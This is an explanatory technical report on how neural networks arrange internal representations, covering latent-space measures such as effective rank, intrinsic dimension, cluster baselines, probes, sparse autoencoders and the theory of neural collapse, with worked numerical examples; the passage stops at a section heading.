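# How neural networks arrange their internal representations: the geometry of latent spaces during and after training

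## What a latent space is and what can be asked about its shape

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers this arithmetic uses. Each layer turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called the layer's activation vector (or representation) of the input. Just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers specify a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A layer's latent space is the space of its possible activation vectors. Running ten thousand photographs through a network gives ten thousand points in that space, and the points may form clumps, curves, sheets or nothing recognisable.

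People often claim that latent spaces are clustered, that they are smooth, and that data sit where energy or surprise is low. Each claim is vague until the layer, the inputs and the measure are specified.

The word "latent" comes from statistics, where a latent variable is a quantity that can't be observed directly. The blog post *Generative modelling in latent space* points out that the meaning has drifted, since a network's latents are often a fixed function of the input and don't represent a hidden physical quantity. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use "latent space" in *Xeno-Interpretability* as a collective name for all the internal spaces of a language model. A model has many such spaces, so a claim about "the" latent space is incomplete unless it specifies a layer.

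### From input to activation vector

A basic layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each number: h = σ(Wx + b). A common σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose b = 0 and W has the rows (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The input (1, 2) gives the activation vector (2, 1). The input (2, 1) gives (4, −1) before the ReLU and (4, 0) after it. The next layer takes the activation vector as its input, and this repeats until the last layer produces a class label or a prediction.

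Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a starting vector, its embedding. Each later layer computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to them, so a token's vector at any depth is its embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

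An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. Its first half, the encoder, maps the input to a smaller representation, the bottleneck, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the input from it. Because the bottleneck has limited room, the encoder has to discard some information. *Generative modelling in latent space* gives the example of a picture of a dog in a field. A good encoder can keep the dog's eyes and record only that there is grass, since viewers rarely notice if individual blades change. Many image generators work entirely in this compressed space. VQGAN, an influential autoencoder, shrinks each side of the image grid by a factor of 16, which leaves 256 times fewer positions to model.

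Engineers choose the size of an autoencoder's bottleneck and often add a penalty that directly shapes its latent space. They don't normally add such a penalty to a language model's residual stream. If an autoencoder's latent space is smooth, the penalty may be the whole explanation, so extending the finding to other networks requires further evidence.

### Distance, direction, spread and curvature

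Suppose a layer has only two coordinates and maps two cat photographs to (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two truck photographs to (−2, −1) and (−1, −2).

The distance between the two cats is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, while the closest cat and truck are about 4.24 apart. Cosine similarity instead depends on the angle between two vectors. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths, which gives (2·1 + 1·2)/(√5·√5) = 0.8 for the two cats. For a cat and a truck it lies between −0.8 and −1. A photograph's nearest neighbour can differ between the two measures. A third cat at (4, 2) has a cosine similarity of 1 with the cat at (2, 1), the highest possible value, but is 2.24 away from it, farther than the cat at (1, 2).

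A direction is an arrow that can start anywhere. Subtracting the average truck (−1.5, −1.5) from the average of the first two cats (1.5, 1.5) gives the arrow (3, 3). Steering means changing an activation vector while the network runs to change the output, and the simplest way to steer is to add an arrow like this one. Adding this arrow to the truck at (−2, −1) gives (1, 2), the exact position of one of the cats, though such exact matches are rare with real activations.

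Covariance describes the spread of a cloud of points. For the original four photographs, each coordinate has a variance of 2.5 and the covariance between the two is 2. The variance is therefore 4.5 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 0.5 along the diagonal (1, −1), which makes the cloud long and thin. The first diagonal accounts for 90% of the total variance.

A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional analogue that looks flat close up. In this report, it means one that activation vectors lie on or near. For example, suppose the months of the year are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and July at (−1, 0). The straight line between them has length 2 and passes through (0, 0), where there is no month, while the route around the circle has length 3.14. The circle lies in a plane, but its intrinsic dimension is one because a single number, the angle, is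 enough to locate a month. Covariance doesn't capture this structure, because the points on the circle have equal spread in every direction, as they would in a filled disc.

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of networks, reports that language models arrange the months in a loop. Goodfire's researchers also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a simulated car driving in a valley. The activation vectors for different car positions lay in order along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car rolled smoothly along the hill. When they instead moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, some predicted frames were garbled, and the car sometimes jumped to another position because the line crossed the curve again. The car experiment is the company's own demonstration on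 one toy system, but it shows why steering along a curve can require a different method from steering in a straight direction.

### Three questions that could have a negative answer

**Do similar inputs lie close together?** In the cat and truck example they do, because every within-class distance is smaller than every between-class distance. In another space, the cats might be scattered among the trucks, or the inputs might form a continuous band with no gaps, so that any division into clusters would be the analyst's choice. The answer also depends on what "similar" means. Two sentences can share a topic but differ in grammar, and a layer may group sentences by one and ignore the other.

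**Do small moves in the space make small changes in the output?** Most standard layers are continuous functions, so a small enough move always makes a small change. The open question is how far an activation can move, and in which directions, before the output changes a lot. In Goodfire's car example, the output changes gradually as the activation moves along the string, but the frames are garbled when it moves off the string.

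**Do activations lie where a probability model assigns high density?** This question requires a few more definitions, because "energy" and "surprise" have exact meanings but are often used loosely.

### Energy and surprisal

An energy is a score E that is low where a probability model puts high density. The link between the two is

p(h) = exp(−E(h)) / Z,

where Z is the total of exp(−E) over the whole space, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The lowest points of the energy are the most probable states, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) explains, and deeper minima carry more probability. In high dimensions Z is usually impossible to compute exactly. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that differences in energy remain useful anyway, and the reason is simple: Z cancels when one compares two points, since p(a)/p(b) = exp(E(b)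 − E(a)).

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of a probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with probability 0.25 has a surprisal of −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits, the same as two heads in a row from a fair coin. A certain event has a surprisal of zero. Taking the negative natural logarithm of the formula above gives −ln p(h) = E(h) + ln Z, so for a given model, energy and surprisal differ only by a constant.

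The simplest model to fit to the four photographs is a Gaussian, a single bell-shaped hump. *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models* (2022) gives its energy as half the squared distance from the mean, scaled by the covariance, plus a constant. Without the constant, the cat at (2, 1) has an energy of 1. The point (2, −1) is just as far from the centre but lies in a direction where the cloud is thin, so its energy is about 4.56, and the model puts about 35 times more density on the cat. This matches the claim, but the lowest energy is at (0, 0), halfway between cats and trucks, where there is no photograph. A model with two humps would have avoided this mistake. Any statement about the energy of activations depends on a fitted model, which can be wrong.

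People also use "surprise" for three different quantities.

- The surprisal of an input measures how improbable a whole sentence or image is. A language model that assigns probability 0.25 to each of four successive tokens gives the sequence 8 bits.
- The surprisal of a next token measures how improbable one continuation is, given the text before it. Language model training pushes down the average of this quantity.
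- The surprisal of an activation vector measures how improbable a point in the latent space is. An ordinary language model does not compute it. A researcher has to fit a separate probability model to a collection of activations first.

The surprisal of an input, of its next token and of its activation vector can differ. "The winner of the raffle is" is an unremarkable input, but the name that follows is hard to predict. A random string of letters repeated five times is a very improbable input, yet its next letter is easy to predict. Neither example shows whether the activation vector is typical. Because activations are continuous, their surprisal comes from a density, which depends on units. Doubling both coordinates in the two-dimensional example adds exactly 2 bits to the surprisal of every point without changing their arrangement. Low next-token surprisal is therefore not evidence by itself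 that activations sit in low-energy regions.

### Why the coordinates are partly arbitrary

Suppose the next layer multiplies the cat's vector (2, 1) by the weights (3, 1) and adds the products, which gives 6 + 1 = 7. If we rotate both the vector and the weights by 90 degrees, to (−1, 2) and (−1, 3), the result is still 1 + 6 = 7, even though every number in the vector and the weights has changed. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines the general case, a functional symmetry, as a change of the weights that leaves the output the same for every possible input.

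*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) demonstrates the same point in a few lines of code, then measures its effect on a middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 896 coordinates per vector. Rotating the activations produced a summed squared difference of about 700,000 from the originals, but did not change a similarity score built from the inner products between vectors. Rotation preserves distances, cosines and the variances along a cloud's main axes, but generally changes the values of individual coordinates. This is one reason why two separately trained networks can store similar content in numbers that look unrelated. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) illustrates this with a Persian cat represented at two incompatible locations.

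In a transformer, the rotation has to be the same at every layer because all layers add to one residual stream. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proved that such a rotation leaves the output unchanged if the network uses RMSNorm, a step between layers that divides each vector by its length. Rotation doesn't change length, so rotating before or after RMSNorm gives the same result. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026). *SliceGPT* handles this by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices. Learned scale factors for individual coordinates need the same treatment. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) lists them, along with a frozen unembedding, among the things that prevent a rotation from leaving the output unchanged.

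In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated a trained model whose normalisation treated all coordinates alike, and its loss barely changed. Yet in a typical layer of their standard 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. If the coordinates were arbitrary, large features should spread across all of them. When the researchers trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, performance held up and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attribute the extreme values to Adam, a common rule for updating weights, because it rescales each weight's update separately. The coordinates of a trained model can therefore reflect how it was trained, in ways that the function it computes does not require.

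Changes other than rotation can also leave a network's output the same. For example, we could add a third unit to the cat and truck layer that outputs 10 for one cat and 0 for the other, and give it a weight of zero in the next layer. The network's output would stay the same, but the distance between the cats would rise from 1.41 to 10.1. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) worked this out for networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. The symmetries they catalogue add, duplicate or rescale features in the activations. Networks that compute exactly the same function can end up with nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs. Making the hidden layer wider increases the range of possible tables, up to a limit.

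The same paper shows that, under certain conditions, the equivalent networks with the smallest sum of squared weights all share one table of similarities. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes training towards such networks but does not guarantee reaching them. Conversely, networks can have representations with nearly the same shape and still compute different functions. Han repaired a damaged language model's activations until their similarity to the original reached about 0.99, but the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average next-token surprisal, was still hundreds to thousands of times higher than the original's.

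### What each kind of study can show

A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, which a real network may not meet. A small experiment on data of known structure can show that a cause is enough to produce a given shape. A snapshot of a trained network shows the shape but not how it arose. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, show when a shape appears and what comes before it. Comparing separately trained networks helps distinguish what recurs from accidents of a single run. Slightly perturbing inputs or activations shows how fast the output changes nearby. A probability model fitted to activations estimates where they are dense. An intervention, such as steering along a proposed curve, can show whether the output depends on the structure the researcher has found.

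## How the shape of a latent space is measured

A layer's activation vectors for ten thousand photographs form a table with one row per photograph. The methods below reduce such a table to a number, a smaller table or a picture, and each can give a striking result even when the points have no interesting structure. Most of the examples use the four photographs from the previous section, with cats at (2, 1) and (1, 2) and trucks at (−2, −1) and (−1, −2).

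### Effective rank

The photographs' variances along the two diagonals, 4.5 and 0.5, are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Dividing them by their total gives shares pᵢ of 0.9 and 0.1. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give exp(0.693) = 2. The photographs give exp(0.325) = 1.38, so their cloud is closer to a line than to a disc. The participation ratio, a similar measure, is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. For the photographs it is 5²/(4.5² + 0.5²) = 1.22.

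These numbers depend on how many inputs the researcher happened to use. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that under simplifying assumptions the usual estimate of the participation ratio follows

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true value),

where P is the number of inputs and Q the number of recorded units. With a true value of 200, 1,000 inputs and 500 units, the estimate comes out at 125. The error arises because the usual formula averages products of activations over pairs of inputs and pairs of units, and includes the pairs in which an input or a unit meets itself. The correction that Chun and colleagues propose leaves those pairs out. On a language model's activations, the corrected value held steady as the sample size changed.

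Rotating the cloud does not change its effective rank, but stretching it along one axis does. If a layer stretched the cloud by a factor of 3 along its thin diagonal, the variance in that direction would rise from 0.5 to 4.5 and the effective rank from 1.38 to 2. The next layer could divide its weights for that direction by 3, and the network would still compute the same function.

A direction can also account for a large share of the variance but matter little to the computation. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from the activations of Pythia-1B, a small public language model. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 22.5%, no better than guessing among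 four options. Keeping the top fifty raised it only to 31.8%.

### Intrinsic dimension

Counting high-variance directions gives the intrinsic dimension only for flat data. The circle of months from the previous section has an effective rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the example of a sphere, which lies in three-dimensional space, though latitude and longitude are enough to locate any point on it.

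A method for measuring a curved set has to work locally. The most common choice for neural networks is the two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN), from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017). It uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

Suppose the density of points is constant out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The volume of a d-dimensional ball grows as the radius to the power d, so the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/x of the centre is x⁻ᵈ. In other words, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds x with probability x⁻ᵈ. The density itself has dropped out of the formula, which is the main attraction of the method. For n points, the best-fitting dimension is

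d = n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

Three points with ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.2 give an estimated dimension of 3/1.281 = 2.34, where 1.281 is the sum of the ratios' natural logarithms. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) gives a shortcut for a single ratio μ, ln 2/ln μ, which treats the ratio as the median. A ratio of 2 then suggests one dimension, 1.41 suggests two and 1.07 suggests ten.

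Facco and colleagues tested the estimator on sets of 2,500 points. It gave 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a sheet rolled up in three dimensions. It gave only 6.05 for a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme outliers, because a few very large ratios dominated the fit. Discarding the top 10% of ratios raised the estimate to 22.16.

The method fails for the twelve months on a circle. Each month has two nearest neighbours at exactly the same distance, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the estimate is infinite. *IdEst* (2026) reports the same failure for evenly spaced points along a helix. The formula assumes random sampling, so random points on a circle would give an estimate near 1.

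Noise is a more common problem. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) calibrated the estimator on noisy spheres with 500 points in 32 dimensions. It estimated the dimension of a circle, which is one, as 18.7. If the circle had a radius of 1, neighbouring points would be about 0.013 apart, while the noise had a scale of 0.05 in each coordinate. The nearest neighbours would then mostly reflect the noise. The paper flagged all its intrinsic-dimension measurements as unreliable and drew no conclusions from them.

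Collecting more data can make this worse, because neighbouring points get closer together until the distances between them are smaller than the noise. Facco and colleagues therefore recommend taking smaller samples of the data and looking for a range of sample sizes where the estimate stays constant. With 50,000 points on a slightly noisy plane, they got the correct answer of 2 from samples of about 1,000. Real data may have no such range. The method in *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) instead enlarges each point's neighbourhood until a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the density within it is constant. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, this lowered the estimate from 15.19 to 13.47.

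Researchers often plot the estimated intrinsic dimension layer by layer. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) did this in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. The largest model they studied was a three-billion-parameter transformer for protein sequences, and its estimate rose to about 32 in the early layers and then fell to between 5 and 7. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rise in the estimate can't be a rise in the intrinsic dimension itself.

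The proof that a layer can't raise the dimension of the data relies on almost every standard layer being Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor L. Everything within distance r of an input therefore ends up within Lr of that input's output. Around a point on a d-dimensional set, the share of data within r shrinks like rᵈ as r gets smaller. After the layer, the share within Lr is at least as large, so it can't shrink faster than rᵈ, and the dimension can't have gone up. Yet Schulte and Rügamer found rising estimates in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They also show that the estimators underestimate the dimension by more as the true dimension grows, but underestimation alone would not explain why the estimates rise when the true dimension can't.

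The proof concerns the limit of vanishingly small distances, but any real sample has gaps. If points about 0.01 apart are sampled from a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, the strip looks like a line, and its estimated dimension is about one. A layer that widens the strip a thousandfold raises the estimate to about two, although the true dimension is two throughout. Facco and colleagues argue that the useful quantity is the number of directions in which the data vary appreciably, and that the strict limit is often irrelevant. If so, a curve of estimated dimension across layers may still describe something real, but it depends on the distance between neighbours and does not count the coordinates that the network needs.

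### Ratios of variance within and between classes

When the points have class labels, their total variance splits exactly into two parts. The within-class part is the average squared distance from a point to its class mean, and the between-class part is the average squared distance from that class mean to the overall mean. For the photographs, these are 0.5 and 4.5, so the ratio of within-class to between-class variance is 0.11. A smaller ratio means the clusters are tighter relative to the spread of their means.

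The result depends on the form of the ratio. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the paper, withdrawn before review, mistakenly divided variance by the fourth power of a distance instead of the second. Doubling every coordinate of the photographs leaves the ordinary ratio at 0.11 but divides the fourth-power version by 4. The withdrawn version had reported a 145-fold improvement in clustering from the smallest to the largest model in one family. Of that, a factor of 64 came from the larger model having 4,096 coordinates per vector instead of 512. With the ordinary ratio, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

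Comparing groups with shuffled labels can suggest clusters that don't exist when the analyst has no labels and finds the groups by running a clustering algorithm on the same points. For example, a single bell curve with a variance of 1 has no clusters. Cutting it in half at the middle gives two groups with means of about −0.80 and 0.80, so the between-group variance is 0.64 and the within-group variance is 0.36. Shuffling the group labels would bring the between-group variance close to zero, which would make the two halves look like strong clusters.

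For this reason, a claim about clusters needs a null baseline, which is the value the measure takes on data without clusters. A good choice is to draw random points from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations, run the same clustering algorithm on them and compute the same ratio. Abrahao did this for language models. On the smaller of two sets of tokens, the learned groups were 20 to 31 times tighter than shuffled groups, while the groups found in the Gaussian clouds were 12 to 25 times tighter. Across both sets of tokens, the ratio for the real activations was only 1.1 to 1.75 times the ratio for the Gaussian clouds.

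The matched Gaussian is a strict baseline because it reproduces some of the learned structure. The cloud of points for the photographs is long in one direction because cats and trucks are far apart, and the Gaussian is just as long in that direction. The excess over the baseline is therefore a lower bound on the learned structure.

### Why an average cosine can't reveal a simplex frame

A simplex frame is a set of K vectors of equal length that sum to zero, with the same angle between every pair. For example, the vectors from the centre of a regular tetrahedron to its four corners form a simplex frame, and the cosine between any two of them is −1/3. To look for such a frame in a trained network, one could subtract the overall mean from each class mean, average the cosines over all pairs and compare the result with −1/(K−1).

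Abrahao proves that this test always succeeds if the lengths are equal. After centring, the vectors v₁ to v_K add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. Multiplying out that square gives

0 = Σₖ ‖vₖ‖² + Σⱼ≠ₖ vⱼ·vₖ.

If every vector has length r, the first sum is Kr². The second has K(K−1) terms, each equal to r² times a cosine, so it equals K(K−1)r² times the mean cosine. The two sums add to zero, so the mean cosine is −1/(K−1) however the vectors are arranged.

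The cats and trucks already meet these conditions, since all four vectors have length √5 and they add up to zero. The cat at (2, 1) has cosines of 0.8 with the other cat and −0.8 and −1 with the trucks, for an average of −1/3. The other three photographs give the same average. But the four points lie in a plane, at the corners of a rectangle. Any rectangle centred on the origin meets the conditions and gives the same average, because each corner has cosines of c, −c and −1 with the others for some number c.

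The standard deviation of the cosines does separate the two shapes, since it is zero for the tetrahedron and about 0.81 for the photographs. The withdrawn version of Abrahao's paper reported a mean cosine of about −0.10 for ten categories and took its closeness to the ideal −0.111 as evidence of a simplex frame, but random groupings of the same data scored as well or better.

### Tables of distances

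Representational similarity analysis compares how two networks, or two layers of one network, represent the same inputs. The researcher runs the inputs through both, computes the distance between the representations of every pair of inputs in each, and correlates the two lists of distances. Rotating either latent space does not affect the comparison, because it leaves these distances unchanged.

Suppose a later layer keeps only the class, placing both cats at 1 and both trucks at −1 on a line. In the first layer, the distance is 1.41 for each same-class pair and 4.24 or 4.47 for the other four pairs. In the later layer, these distances become 0 and 2. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.998, even though the later layer has lost every difference between the two cats. When inputs fall into a few obvious groups, the correlation depends mostly on the distances between groups,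 so a high value is weak evidence about the finer arrangement. Computing the correlation separately within each group would expose the loss. The correlation is also a poor guide to function. As the previous section explained, networks that compute the same function can have nearly uncorrelated distance tables, and a damaged model can still have a high correlation.

Centred kernel alignment compares tables of inner products instead of distances, and neighbour overlap counts how many nearest neighbours two layers share. Every such method requires a choice about which differences to ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites a result by Kornblith and colleagues on measures that ignore every invertible linear change. If a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, such a measure generally gives any two sets of activations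 a perfect score.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a layer's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. It computes w·h + b for an activation vector h, and the sign of the result gives the predicted class. With w = (1, 1) and b = 0, both cats score 3 and both trucks score −3.

A probe's high accuracy on its training examples means little in a large space. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 896 coordinates per vector, and 500 typical points in such a space are linearly separable under any labelling, including a random one. The probe therefore has to succeed on new examples, and a second probe trained on shuffled labels provides the baseline.

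Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present. If the unused third unit from the previous section recorded the brightness of each photograph, a probe could read it perfectly even though the network never used it. Only an intervention on the activations can show that the network uses the information.

A failed linear probe is also ambiguous, because the information may be present but not linearly separable. On the circle of months, for example, no straight line separates January and July from April and October, even though a month's position on the circle determines which pair it belongs to.

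Researchers sometimes reuse a probe's weights as a steering direction. Yao and colleagues explain why this requires an extra assumption. For the photographs, the arrow from trucks to cats is (3, 3), which has the same direction as the probe (1, 1). Doubling the first coordinate of every activation changes the arrow to (6, 3), but a probe that gives the same scores as before has weights (0.5, 1). The cosine between them drops from 1 to 0.8, so whether they point in the same direction depends on the choice of coordinates.

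### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires the researcher to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for properties without labels. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + Σ xᵢWᵢ.

Here the Wᵢ are dictionary directions of length 1, and most of the coefficients xᵢ are zero. In a common version, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Researchers then look at the inputs that give a direction a large coefficient and try to name the concept that direction represents.

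This procedure assumes that concepts are directions and that activations are sums of them. That assumption can hide a shape such as the circle of months. Four directions, pointing right, up, left and down, can rebuild all twelve months exactly, but February, 30 degrees round from January, then needs coefficients of 0.87 and 0.5, which add up to 1.37. A dictionary with a separate direction for each month is also exact, and February needs only a single coefficient of 1. The penalty is therefore lower for twelve separate entries than for four shared ones. With twelve entries, the order of the months is recorded only in the angles between them, so a list of the entries would not show the circle. Experiments are needed to establish whether this happens in real language models.

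The dictionary isn't unique either. Yao and colleagues note that different combinations of directions and coefficients can give identical reconstructions, and that the sparsity penalty narrows the choice but doesn't generally reduce it to one. Stretching an axis also changes the squared error, and therefore which dictionary is best. A low error doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction keeps the information the network needs, since in the experiment by Li and colleagues the fifty highest-variance directions of Pythia-1B were far from sufficient for the science test.

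### Persistent homology

Persistent homology tests directly for loops, which none of the measures so far does. It connects nearby points, gradually increasing the distance that counts as near, and fills in the triangle between any three points that are all connected to each other. It records the distance at which each loop appears and the distance at which triangles fill it in. A loop that lasts over a wide range of distances is a better candidate for real structure than one that disappears at once. The same procedure tracks separate clumps and, in higher dimensions, hollow cavities.

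When the twelve months lie on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart. If the joining distance is below 0.52, the twelve points stay separate. At 0.52 they join into a ring, and this loop lasts until 1.73, when triangles large enough to cover the centre appear.

The four photographs also produce a loop, which appears at 4.24, when the long sides of the rectangle connect, and vanishes at 4.47, when the diagonals do. Cats and trucks have no circular structure, so short-lived loops, like any other result, need a null baseline. A single stray point can also remove most of a real loop's lifetime. If one activation lands at the centre of the months, it is at distance 1 from all of them, so triangles fill the ring at 1 instead of 1.73.

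### Projection plots

Many papers show activations as a two-dimensional scatter plot. The simplest way to make one is principal component analysis, which keeps the two directions with the most variance. This projection can shorten distances but not lengthen them, so points that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full space. Points that overlap in the plot may still be far apart in the full space.

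t-SNE and UMAP instead try to keep neighbours together. t-SNE gives each pair of points a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is their distance in the full space, and then arranges the points on the page so that similar weights hold there. It chooses σ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. UMAP builds a network of nearest neighbours, also rescales distances around each point, and draws the network.

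This design makes the gaps between clusters unreliable. With σ = 1, a neighbour at distance 1 has a weight of 0.61. At distance 5 the weight is about 0.000004, and at distance 10 it is more than a thousand trillion times smaller again. Moving two clusters from 5 apart to 10 apart therefore makes almost no difference to t-SNE's target arrangement. Cluster sizes are just as hard to interpret. If one cluster is ten times wider than another but otherwise identical, its σ is also ten times larger, so the two can appear the same size in the plot.

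In a simplex frame of ten classes, every class mean is equally far from every other, but a flat plot can place at most three points at equal distances from each other. Any such plot will therefore make some classes look more closely related than others. Both methods can also break a continuous band into separate clusters, so clusters in a plot are a reason to check for gaps in the full space, using a matched Gaussian cloud for comparison.

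## Theory: the arrangements that training objectives favour

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a number called the loss. Some arrangements of activation vectors allow a lower loss than others, and for a few common loss functions researchers have proved which arrangement allows the lowest. Such a proof predicts the shape of a trained network's latent space only if its assumptions roughly hold and training gets close to the optimum.

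### Neural collapse

The last layer of an image classifier turns an activation vector h into a score wₖ·h + bₖ for each of K classes. The network converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the average surprisal of the correct label. It stays above zero even when the network labels every training image correctly, so engineers often keep training past that point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described four changes that happen in this late phase:

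- The activations of each class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, approach a simplex frame.
- The weight vector wₖ of each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to h.

Together these make up neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues observed in three network designs on seven image datasets. In a simplex frame of K class means, the cosine between any two means is −1/(K−1), as derived in the previous section. For three classes the cosine is −1/2, so the means are 120 degrees apart. For ten it is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and for a thousand the means are almost at right angles.

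### Why balanced classes favour a simplex frame

A full analysis would have to follow each image through every layer. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) avoids this by treating the last activation vector of each training image as a free variable, as if training could place it anywhere. The justification is that large networks can fit almost any function on their training data. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied this unconstrained features model with a loss close to the one engineers use:

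average cross-entropy + (λ₁/2) Σ‖wₖ‖² + (λ₂/2) Σ‖hᵢ‖² + (λ₃/2) ‖b‖².

The last three terms are weight decay. In practice, engineers penalise the weights of all layers rather than the activations, but small weights also keep activations short. Without any penalty, the loss could keep falling as the vectors grew longer.

Zhu and colleagues proved that if every class has the same number of examples and h has at least K coordinates, every global minimum of this loss is fully collapsed, with the class means in a simplex frame. A simplified version of the argument has two parts.

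The first part explains why each class shrinks to a point. With the weights held fixed, the activation h of each cat image adds a cross-entropy term and a penalty on its length to the loss. The sum of these two terms is a convex function of h with a single minimum. This function is the same for every cat image, so all their activations end up at the same point.

The second part concerns the positions of the classes. Let the margin (wₖ − wⱼ)·hₖ be the amount by which class k's score exceeds class j's on an image of class k. (The biases cancel when we average over all pairs.) The loss for class k is ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−margin)), where j runs over the other classes. Because of the exponential, shrinking one of two equal margins raises the loss more than growing the other by the same amount lowers it, so for a given average margin the loss is lowest when all margins are equal. For vectors of limited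 length, the average margin is largest when the weight vectors sum to zero and each hₖ points along wₖ. Equal margins then require ‖wₖ‖² − wⱼ·wₖ to be the same for every pair. Since the weight vectors sum to zero, adding this quantity over all j ≠ k gives K‖wₖ‖², which must therefore be the same for every k. So the weight vectors all have the same length and every pair has the same inner product, which makes them a simplex frame.

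For example, suppose that cats, dogs and trucks have weights and activations of length 2. If the three classes are 120 degrees apart, each correct score is 4, each wrong score is −2 and the loss is about 0.005. If the dogs are instead 60 degrees from the cats, with the trucks 150 degrees from both, a cat's score for "dog" rises to 2 and the loss rises to about 0.085, 17 times higher. Moving the dogs closer to the cats increases the loss even though dogs look more like cats than trucks do.

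Zhu and colleagues proved that if h has more than K coordinates, this loss has no local minima where training can get stuck. Every point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction in which the loss decreases, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes such saddles. So in this model, collapse doesn't depend on the choice of training algorithm.

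The result requires at least K − 1 dimensions, because a simplex frame of K vectors spans that many. A language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens using a few thousand coordinates therefore can't form one. A final ReLU makes all activations non-negative, so they can't be centred on zero, but the biases can compensate, and the class means can still form a simplex frame after centring.

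The model's largest omission is the input. The loss above doesn't include the images, so two nearly identical photographs with different labels are as easy to separate as any other pair. Zhu and colleagues also trained large networks on randomly assigned labels and still observed collapse. This supports the assumption that a large network can place its training activations freely, but it also means that collapse is not evidence that the classes are meaningful. Because the model defines activations only for training images, it can't predict where a new image's activations will lie.

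### From free activations to deep networks

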